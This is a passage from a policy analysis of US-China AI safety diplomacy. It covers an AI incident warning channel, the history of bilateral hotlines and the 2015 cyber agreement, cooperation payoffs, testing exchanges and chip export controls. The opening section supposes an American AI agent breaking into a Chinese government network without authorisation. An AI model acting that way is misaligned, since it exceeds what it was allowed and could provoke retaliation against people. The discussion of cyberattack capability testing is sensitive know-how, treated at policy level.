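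Elmgren and Koh would reduce the problem by handling hostile acts by states through other mechanisms. That works once investigators know who was responsible, but they usually do not know in the first hours, when a warning matters.

The timing of a message can tell the recipient more than its wording. Say that Beijing finds an American agent in a government network and considers accident and espionage equally likely. If it has already complained, nearly any government would answer that the intrusion was an accident. If an innocent government always gave that answer and a guilty one gave it 90% of the time, the probability of an accident would rise only from 50% to

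0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.45), or about 53%.

A warning that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything is different, because a spy who sends one exposes his own operation. If innocent governments gave such a warning in 60% of cases and guilty ones in 5%, the probability of an accident would rise to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.025), or about 92%.

These numbers are invented, but if early warnings are more credible, slow detection damages trust as well as safety. If a company takes two months to discover what its agent did, the victim may find out before the company can warn it.

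The recipient can also check some of the warning. If it names the systems the agent entered and when, Chinese technicians can compare these details with their own records. A match would show that the sender knows about the break-in, though it would not prove that nobody ordered it. American companies' public disclosures provide another check, since a government that falsely blamed a company's agent would need the company and its staff to keep quiet. This check would be less reliable for a warning from Beijing, because Chinese companies have less freedom to contradict their government.

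A warning can also be useful even if the recipient doesn't believe it. The recipient can block the agent and protect its data whatever the sender intended. The two governments should therefore agree that the recipient never has to hold back its defences because of a warning, which would also make a false warning less useful to the sender. An honest warning might prevent retaliation in the first hours if it gives leaders a reason to wait for evidence.

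Practice would help officials judge which messages to believe. A Tsinghua expert quoted by Concordia AI warned that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. The expert suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, as well as a way to communicate about incidents. In an exercise, each side could send the other a mix of true and false reports about an invented break-in, then measure how long its own staff took to sort the reports they received.

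## What happened to earlier US-China agreements and hotlines

The AI incident channel would add to the emergency lines that Washington and Beijing have already set up. Their armed forces have had a forum on maritime safety since 1998 and a telephone link since 2008, and in 2015 the two governments promised to restrain hacking for commercial gain. Officials on both sides have repeatedly cut off contact after a dispute and later restored most of it. The table lists the main breaks.

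| Channel | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military contacts, 1989 | Crackdown on protesters around Tiananmen Square | Washington suspended contacts | About four years | President Clinton's decision to re-engage China's leaders |
| Military contacts, 2001 | Collision of a Chinese fighter with an American reconnaissance plane | Washington approved contacts only case by case | Over a year and a half for the main defence talks | Visits by Chinese leaders in 2002 |
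| Military exchanges, 2010 | Arms sale to Taiwan | Beijing suspended exchanges | 9 months to a maritime safety meeting, 12 to a visit by the US defence secretary | A Chinese invitation to the secretary, shortly before a summit |
| Military talks, August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Beijing cancelled commanders' calls, policy talks and maritime safety meetings | 17 to 25 months | Biden-Xi summit at Woodside |
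| Civilian cooperation, August 2022 | The same visit | Beijing suspended climate talks and four kinds of work against crime and illegal migration | 3 months for climate, at least 15 for narcotics | Biden-Xi summits in Bali and at Woodside |
| Defence ministers' calls, February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Beijing declined a call | 14 months until the ministers next held talks | Woodside summit |
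| Arms control talks, July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Beijing put off a second round | Still suspended when Biden left office | Nothing |
| Science and technology agreement, August 2024 | Negotiators missed a deadline | The agreement lapsed | 108 days | A narrower text |

Most of the restorations followed a meeting between leaders. Kurt Campbell, who handled Asia policy at the Pentagon in the 1990s, argued in 2005 that security ties can only follow the wider relationship, and the cases in the table mostly fit his argument.

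### Calls that nobody answered

In 1997, Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told a Chinese naval officer that he wished he had had the officer's telephone number during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995-1996. An American officer later wrote that Prueher now had it. In April 2001, when Prueher was ambassador in Beijing, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The plane made an emergency landing on Hainan island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. According to Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), a history written for Congress, China's foreign ministry and military would not answer or return Prueher's calls in the first hours of the crisis.

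Washington then cut back contacts too. The Pentagon drafted a memo suspending them altogether, but the White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld decided on each one separately. He ruled out purely social contacts and visits by ships and aircraft. The main defence talks resumed in late 2002, after President Jiang Zemin visited George W. Bush in Texas.

The Pentagon formally proposed a military hotline with China in February 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement four years later. An American commander first used the line in May 2008 to discuss relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it when Chinese ships harassed American surveillance vessels in March 2009. Kan reports that China's military did not agree to actually use the line until May 2011. By 2013, senior officers and ministers were using it for routine conversations.

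Those conversations did not guarantee an answer in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States and that Washington said was spying. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. The equipment worked, and the two militaries already had a written procedure, an annex on crisis communications that they had completed by September 2015, according to a White House fact sheet from that month. The crisis memorandum they planned in September 2026 would therefore not be their first text on the subject.

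Hotlines between the two countries have gone unused for different reasons. The American secretary chose not to call in 2009, while the Chinese minister declined to answer in 2023. A duty to confirm receipt of a message could make the AI incident channel more reliable, but it would address only the failure to answer.

### August 2022 and the slow return

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures. It "cancelled" three military exchanges: talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It also "suspended" five civilian exchanges, on climate change, narcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. Wang reported in *China cancels range of US exchanges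 after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (2022) that the ministry called the measures justified and not excessive.

All three military items that Beijing cancelled, rather than suspended, later resumed. A translation published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute (2022), a US Air Force research centre, describes them as a phone call and meetings. If that wording is accurate, Beijing called off particular events but left the underlying agreements in force, which made the exchanges easier to resume.

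Climate talks resumed first, after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. The presidents agreed to restore military contacts a year later at Woodside, and the two countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December 2023. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime meetings in April. The commanders' calls resumed in September, completing the restoration ten months after the Woodside agreement. The Geneva meeting on AI took place while these contacts were being restored.

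### The arms control talks of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first formal arms control dialogue in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. The dialogue was part of an effort to ease mistrust before the Biden-Xi summit in Woodside later that month. On 17 July 2024, Chinese spokesman Lin Jian confirmed that Beijing would "hold off" on a second round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. He said responsibility "fully lies with the US", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

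Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024) lists the sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting: $300 million in December, $75 million in February, and $300 million and $360 million in June, just over $1 billion in total. Congress had also appropriated $2 billion in April to finance arms for Taiwan. Lin said further exchanges depended on the United States respecting China's "core interests". The State Department replied that linking nuclear talks to arms sales undermined strategic stability and raised the risk of an arms race.

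Beijing suspended the arms control talks but kept the newly restored military talks. That September, with the arms control talks still suspended, its regional commander spoke to his American counterpart for the first time. The choice makes sense if Beijing valued the arms control talks least and the arms sale gave it a reason to stop discussing its arsenal, which it had not much wanted to do. Lin's explanation may still be sincere, since Beijing could have had both reasons.

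The suspension did not stop all nuclear diplomacy, since Xi agreed to the Lima statement four months later. A break in one channel is therefore poor evidence that Beijing will refuse to discuss the same subject in others.

### Two agreements that lasted

The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, and it has outlasted the 2001 collision, several arms sales and the Pelosi visit. Kan describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". It committed the two sides to hold meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but set no rules for encounters or for communication in a crisis.

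Meetings under the agreement were irregular, and the two sides held none in 2007. The first joint exercise under it, a search and rescue drill, took place in 2006 after eight years of discussion. At a session in October 2010, American officers complained about unsafe manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese side denied that another collision could be an accident and said American operations would be the cause.

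Better communication could not settle that dispute, because the United States wanted its ships and planes to operate safely near China, while China wanted them to leave. Randall Schriver, a former American defence official, argued in 2009 that Beijing cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement it had signed. A safety forum can help governments that both want to avoid a collision, but it is less useful to a government that thinks the risk of a collision may keep its rival away.

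By contrast, the science and technology agreement lasted because many officials and scientists had their own projects under it to protect. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations, and successive governments renewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that it covers about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from influenza to nuclear safety.

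By 2023 the agreement had powerful critics in Washington. In 2017, American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to joint projects that China had commercialised with no benefit to the United States. Critics also said China had withheld influenza strains needed for vaccines. Supporters replied that the agreement gave American researchers legal protection in China and access to large health studies. After two six-month extensions, the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024.

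The two governments signed a replacement protocol on 13 December 2024 and backdated it to the day of the lapse, according to Lan's *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (2024). The protocol runs for five years, covers only basic research, and has new provisions on sharing data and protecting researchers. The State Department said the protocol does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. American policy includes AI in that category.

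Negotiators saved the agreement by removing much of what made it controversial. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* notes that hardly anyone paid attention when the updated text appeared in April 2025, amid disputes over trade and student visas. Obscurity may have protected the agreement, since politicians gain little by attacking something few voters have heard of. The AI Dialogue lacks that protection because two presidents announced it.

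### What Obama and Xi promised in 2015

The cyber agreement is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. It dealt with damage done through computer networks, where the attacker is hard to identify, and it came with a hotline. It also went further than the maritime agreement because each government made a promise about its own conduct.

The United States threatened sanctions while negotiating its 2015 cyber agreement with China. That April, Barack Obama authorised sanctions on people involved in serious cyberattacks, and in September news reports said his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He and Xi announced the agreement nine days later.

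According to the White House fact sheet, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. Each would respond promptly to the other's requests for information about malicious activity and help investigate cybercrime, as far as its own laws allowed. A group of senior experts would discuss rules of behaviour for states. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well the two sides answered each other's requests, and a hotline would be set up for problems with those requests.

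The central promise left out most spying. Stealing the design of a fighter aircraft would have broken it if the hacker was working for a Chinese manufacturer, but not if the design was for China's air force. The two thefts could look identical on the victim's computers, so investigators often could not tell which kind they were looking at without knowing who finally used the data. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, makes this point about navigation technology, which has military and commercial uses.

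### The fall in intrusions

FireEye examined 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It found that the groups had entered victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. More than 70 intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013. From September 2015 to June 2016, it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

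FireEye dates the start of the decline in Chinese breaches to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, but many readers credited the agreement with the decline. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, opens by saying that Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise and cites a 90% fall in breaches over two years. The agreement was less than nine months old at the time, so most of those two years came before it.

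A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the number of active intrusions fell by the same proportion every month, from 70 in April 2014 to 5 in May 2016. That is a fall of about 10% a month, which would have left

70 × 0.9¹⁷, or about 12

in September 2015. On this path, 58 of the 65 intrusions that disappeared would have gone before the agreement existed. The real decline was less even, with an extra drop just before Xi's visit. FireEye suspects that this drop may have been meant to spare him embarrassment.

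FireEye offers three other explanations. Xi was centralising China's military hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations, beginning with FireEye's own report of February 2013 on a Chinese army unit. And the US government had begun to punish offenders, charging five Chinese officers with economic espionage in May 2014.

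The timing best fits the criminal charges, which came just as the count began to fall. Exposure alone had not obviously reduced the hacking, since the count was still above 70 fourteen months after FireEye's report. The main reorganisation of China's military hackers came at the end of December 2015, too late to start the decline, although Xi's anti-corruption campaign began earlier. But one coincidence in timing is weak evidence, and FireEye credits all three causes, though it had a commercial interest in the idea that exposing hackers works.

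Part of the fall in break-ins may not have been real. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, and some Chinese groups were getting better at hiding. The blog emptywheel pointed out that companies often discover a break-in months or years later, so the most recent figures were likely to rise. One intruder on FireEye's list first entered an American software company in December 2012 and returned in early 2016. Some hackers had also changed targets. One group stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but later broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

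The agreement may still have had an effect that these figures cannot show, since the decline might have stopped or reversed without it. FireEye describes ten intrusions or groups of intrusions into companies between late 2015 and mid-2016. The hackers had gathered files in some of them, but FireEye does not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them during that period. The Chinese government may have told its hackers to stop short of commercial theft, or the hackers may have been caught early.

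Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, listed several causes, including the threat of sanctions, and said "they all contributed to a positive result", according to NDTV. If he was right, the effects of pressure and diplomacy are hard to separate, because the threat helped to produce the agreement. A senior American official would not yet say that China was fully complying, but he said the second round of talks, in June 2016, had gone well. China had sent senior officials even after the American homeland security secretary withdrew because of a mass shooting in Orlando.

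### The return of the hackers

Trump's first administration folded the ministers' dialogue into a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which appears to have met only once, in October 2017. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies in a campaign it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The US government said it was concerned that the hacking violated the 2015 commitments. China denied the accusations.

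It is hard to say whether the hacking increased because the agreement had failed or because relations had soured for other reasons. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and the threat of sanctions that had accompanied the promise had lost its force because China could expect tariffs whether or not it complied.

Later complaints went beyond commercial theft. When the science agreement was renewed in December 2024, The Washington Times (2024) noted that the Biden administration had signed it despite damaging hacking operations linked to the Chinese state. By then, American agencies had reported Chinese hackers inside telephone networks and in systems that run water and power supplies. The 2015 promise dealt with commercial theft, the kind of hacking that hurt American companies most. It did not cover spying on telephone calls or preparing to sabotage a power grid, which are arguably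 more dangerous and more likely to cause a military crisis.

### Two readings of the record

Many American officials believe that Beijing uses contact as leverage, suspending talks because Washington wants them more and hoping to win concessions for resuming them. Kan records that China's military repeatedly blamed suspensions on "obstacles" that only the United States could remove, including arms sales to Taiwan, reconnaissance flights and legal limits on military exchanges. At a meeting of retired officers in 2008, the Chinese side asked the Americans to help with some of the same complaints.

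In 2014, Campbell gave a further reason, writing that the United States deters opponents by displaying its strength, whereas China deters them by keeping them uncertain. If Chinese commanders think American captains will keep their distance when they cannot predict what Chinese forces will do, a working hotline removes some of that protection by making those forces more predictable. This would explain why China closes the lines during the crises the United States set them up for.

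Chinese officials blame the same events on American escalation. They say Washington sells weapons to Taiwan and sends reconnaissance planes along China's coast, then asks for talks to contain the consequences. In their view, a safety agreement mainly benefits the side creating the danger, because that side can continue at less risk. Lin made this case in July 2024, when he said the United States had ignored repeated protests, and China Daily (2024) carried it under a headline that blamed Washington for the breakdown.

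Every Chinese break in the table followed an American act that Beijing opposed, as expected under either reading. The way the breaks ended is more informative. Beijing resumed contact after the 2010 and 2022 breaks even though Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. If China wanted a concession on Taiwan, it did not visibly get one. The suspensions look more like a temporary penalty that Beijing lifts when a summit gives it a reason.

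The Chinese account also has gaps. Pelosi led a separate branch of government, so the Biden administration did not control her travel as it controlled arms sales. China also continued the arms control channel, at least formally, through the sales of December 2023 and February 2024, so American escalation did not automatically lead to a break.

Washington has also withheld contact as a penalty, in 1989 and 2001. In 2011, an American defence official said that military contacts should not serve as a reward or a punishment, although his own department had used them as a punishment ten years earlier. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, suggests a less cynical explanation for some of the friction. It found that Washington starts with low-level contacts that may lead to trust, while Beijing wants political agreement first. A government that takes Beijing's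 approach will naturally stop working-level talks when political relations turn bad, whether or not it expects to gain anything.

### What a handful of cases can show

Seven of the eight breaks in the table ended with at least some contact restored, but eight cases are limited evidence that US-China channels recover. Even if the chance of recovery were only 60%, seven or more recoveries out of eight would happen about 11% of the time. The cases are also not independent, since two of them come from Pelosi's visit.

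The recovery rate depends as much on which cases are included as on how many. The defence ministries' 2008 nuclear seminar and the cyber dialogue never resumed, and adding them to the table gives seven recoveries out of ten. The Geneva AI talks lapsed and were then replaced, so they could be counted as a recovery or a failure. As with unofficial talks, it is easy to miss those that ended without an announcement, so the full recovery rate is probably lower than the one in the table.

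Testing whether hotlines prevent escalation would require comparing crises with and without them. The 2001 collision happened before the military hotline existed. The hotline existed during the 2009 and 2023 crises, but the defence chiefs did not speak on it. None of the three crises led to fighting. These cases do not show what a hotline does when people use it, and any problems settled by a quiet call may never have become public.

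The balloon crisis alone shows that a signed procedure does not guarantee that the other side will answer. A better test of how often such breakdowns happen would start with the events that might trigger them. Researchers could list every American arms sale to Taiwan since 1979 and check which ones led China to suspend talks. The sales that did not would serve as a rough control group.

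## How competition over chips and models limits safety talks

Rivalry over AI may limit what Washington and Beijing tell each other more than disputes over Taiwan do, though those disputes caused most of the recent breaks in contact. Both governments want to avoid accidents, but each also wants better technology than the other. During the years of the AI talks, the United States has mostly tightened its export controls, which restrict the sale and remote use of advanced chips.

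### When cooperation pays

Suppose two governments agree to share what they learn about AI safety, but each can cheat by taking the other's findings and withholding its own. In each round, each government earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a government that cheats alone earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If they play only one round, cheating earns more whatever the other side does. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike the choice about automating nuclear launches that the American commission on AI described in 2021.

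Repeated meetings can make cooperation worthwhile. Say that each government cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again after that, and that p is the chance of another round. There will then be 1 ÷ (1 − p) rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth 3 ÷ (1 − p). Cheating brings 5 points now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + p ÷ (1 − p). Cooperation pays at least as well if

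p ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Both governments therefore need to believe that the probability of another round, p, is at least 0.5. Competition over AI can raise that threshold. If nobody notices cheating until the end of a second round, the cheater collects 5 points twice, and p must be at least 0.71. If cheating could bring a lasting technological lead worth 20 points instead of 5, p must be at least (20 − 3) ÷ (20 − 1), or about 0.89.

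The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because Beijing has usually resumed contact after a dispute. With the original payoffs, a one-round punishment would never take away more than the 2 points the cheater had gained.

Warning the other side of an accident may be a different game, because a government that keeps quiet risks having its accident mistaken for an attack. Suppose each government earns 4 points if both report their accidents and 2 if neither does. A government that stays silent while the other reports earns 3, because it learns about the other's accidents but risks retaliation for its own. A government that reports alone earns 0, because it exposes a weakness and gets nothing in return.

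If one government reports, the other now does best by reporting too. If q is the chance that the other government will report, reporting has an expected payoff of 4q and silence has one of 3q + 2(1 − q), so reporting is at least as good as silence when q is at least two-thirds. This requires no threats, but each government must trust the other enough to expect a report. A shorter message could reduce the trust needed. If it gave away less, and so raised the payoff for reporting alone from 0 to 1, the threshold for q would fall to one-half.

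These payoffs are invented, but they suggest why the two halves of Bessent's plan for the AI Dialogue may fare differently. An incident channel can work even if the rivals expect nothing from each other but honesty. In an exchange of testing methods, each side is tempted to take the other's methods and withhold its own, so the exchange needs both sides to expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time, or to have something to share that reveals little.

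### What rivals can share

How much an exchange reveals to a rival depends on its subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each of four technical areas could advance the most capable AI worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a rival an opening for sabotage. Its analysis is based on technical details and past cases rather than experiments. The table gives an example from each area and the main danger the paper describes.

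| Area | Example | Main danger of working on it with a rival | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a hidden way to fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments push standards that favour their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build harmful systems | Higher |
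| Evaluations | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Testing techniques help the rival improve its own models | Higher |

Protocols did well because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. They include rules on which AI incidents to report and to whom. The US-China incident channel still lacks such rules.

Evaluations are harder because testers have to get a model to perform at its best, and some of the techniques for doing this also improve its ordinary work. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the phrase into their models' standing instructions. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

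Bucknall and colleagues all work at Western institutions, and they did not try to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. Their ranking is therefore a guide to which areas are safe to discuss, and these may not be the areas that most need discussion.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared US and Chinese concerns in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents line by line in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

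The overlap was strong on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and outside experts. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and most kinds of testing. It was weak in areas including privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as computing power, the subject of the chip dispute.

Even where American and Chinese testing moderately overlaps, its purpose can differ. The concern in American documents was whether a model would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than it already is with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree on the need to "test for chemical risks" and have different tests in mind.

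Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and their American evidence relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence is dated too, because the Shanghai AI Lab has now tested for extreme risks much as American companies do. The grades also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed.

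Saad Siddiqui helped to lead both studies, but they differ on testing. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, while Bucknall and colleagues place such evaluations among the harder subjects to share. Officials could follow both studies by agreeing on which dangers to test for and what results should cause alarm, without sharing their testing techniques.

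### What Bessent could exchange

A hypothetical example shows what Bessent might share and what he might withhold if the two sides exchange testing practices as he proposed. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that they test whether a model can break into a power grid's controls, and that a developer must stop and add safeguards if the model succeeds in one of 20 attempts. China would learn what the United States considers dangerous. But if the Americans also handed over the prompts and software that raise the success rate from one in 20 to eight in 20, they would be giving China a better cyberweapon.

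The officials could also compare when during development they test models, who can delay a release, and how testers make sure that a model has not seen the answers during training. Some of this is already public. When Siddiqui and colleagues did their research, a white paper by the Chinese company Tencent discussed evaluations that American developers were running. Washington would risk little by explaining practices its companies have published, but Beijing might not learn much from the explanation.

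Singer, who was one of Bucknall's co-authors, followed the same reasoning when he proposed withholding sensitive prompts.

### Chips and copying, December 2024 to September 2026

On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration announced new limits on chip-making technology and on the fast memory that AI chips use. It also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, says the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI. In a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, Sullivan, who had just negotiated the Lima statement, promised to "proactively and aggressively safeguard" American technology. He evidently thought the United States could hold China back in AI and still agree with it on nuclear risk.

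In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration extended the controls to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export advanced chips or the weights of the most capable closed models to any country, with exceptions for close allies, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

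Trump's officials have treated at least one export control as negotiable. In September 2025, they extended existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the restricted lists. In November, after trade talks with Beijing, they suspended this extension for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Washington defends export controls on national security grounds, but the suspension gave Beijing reason to think it could bargain over them. American officials have tried to prevent such bargaining in the AI talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not part of the New York session that September.

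In June 2026, while the two governments were preparing for official talks, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). Access to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, was already a source of tension.

Bessent went further in September, telling a House committee that Chinese models "distill" from American ones. He called this "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, so the complaint is about doing it without permission. His quoted remarks include no evidence of how much copying contributed to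 Chinese models.

The accusation of copying complicates any exchange on testing. Chip controls cannot stop a company from collecting another model's answers, and a joint test of an American model would produce thousands of them, many on the subjects where the model is strongest. American companies that suspect Chinese developers of copying would have good reason to refuse such a test. Exchanging written testing procedures would avoid the problem, because neither side would need to use the other's model.

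### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Exporters would need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) estimates that the threshold equals 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 334 of its newer B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in most countries import more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

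The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling to China. It restricts foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs. Sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre's operator refuses to tell them, the department will presume that the seller knew of a violation. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so it leaves Chinese companies free to rent computing power there.

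Lawyers doubt that the department has the authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill to change the law. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. The department now also says that a 2023 rule already forbade some of these arrangements, so companies may have broken the law by doing what they thought was legal.

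Beijing objected at once. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

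The department described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent ran both the Treasury and the American side of the AI talks, and the rule appeared six days after his speech about guarding against shared risks. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that he had pushed the rule through. His involvement in both made it harder for Beijing to see the controls and the talks as separate policies.

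### The Nvidia affair

The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He had admitted to an affair with a businesswoman in the chip trade. American authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence and are investigating whether she was involved in smuggling chips. China's foreign ministry has called the spying claim "groundless", according to The Straits Times. Before the resignation, Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised.

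The affair removed the best-known opponent of chip controls on China, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* points out. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, said the affair drove the new rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. It probably influenced the rule's timing more than its content, since the rule runs to 132 pages and Congress had been considering the same restriction since at least January.

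The scandal also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company with ties to the businesswoman, Mint reports. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy on chips. WilmerHale also sees a sign of division in the Commerce Department's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. If Chen and WilmerHale are right, Beijing has to consider that new controls may not be intended as a message to China.

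Trump said he did not raise Huang's case with Xi. A spying scandal could have given either leader a reason to cancel their meeting, but both chose to ignore it in public.

### Why the Shenzhen meeting went ahead

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule appeared. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. The Chinese readout did not mention chips. A major new control at least did not stop them from meeting or Xi from raising AI safety.

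But the meeting was a weak test of whether AI talks can survive such disputes. Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific that week and could not have snubbed Trump without spoiling his own summit. Both men also wanted to preserve their trade truce. The rule may also have had no practical effect yet. Lawyers quoted in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected it to come into force only on publication, which was scheduled for the day of the meeting.

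The immediate harm to China may have been smaller than Beijing implied. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 chips that Washington lets Nvidia sell them, because China was developing its own chips. If he is right, Chinese companies may already have expected to lose access to American chips.

In earlier disputes, Beijing usually cut off working-level talks and used presidential summits to restore them. If it wanted to penalise Washington for the chip rule, it would therefore most likely delay the AI Dialogue. The silence about the round reported for 27 November is equally consistent with such a penalty and an ordinary scheduling problem, and neither government has linked it to the chip rule.

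Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough "institutional capacity" to reduce the need for presidents to step in. Trump described a more personal arrangement when he told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". In the repeated game, the chance of another round would then depend on both men staying in office.

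### Who gains from talking

One American argument is that talks help the country that is behind. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent's view that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. China could gain by persuading the United States to slow down, or by learning how American companies build and test their models. *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (The Tribune) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. His remark after the Washington summit that he was not looking to "open it up" suggests he had both dangers in mind.

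This argument is strong against a joint slowdown and against sharing the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities, but much weaker against incident warnings, which don't require either country to slow down and can be limited to a few facts. The leading country can also gain by making its rival safer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too.

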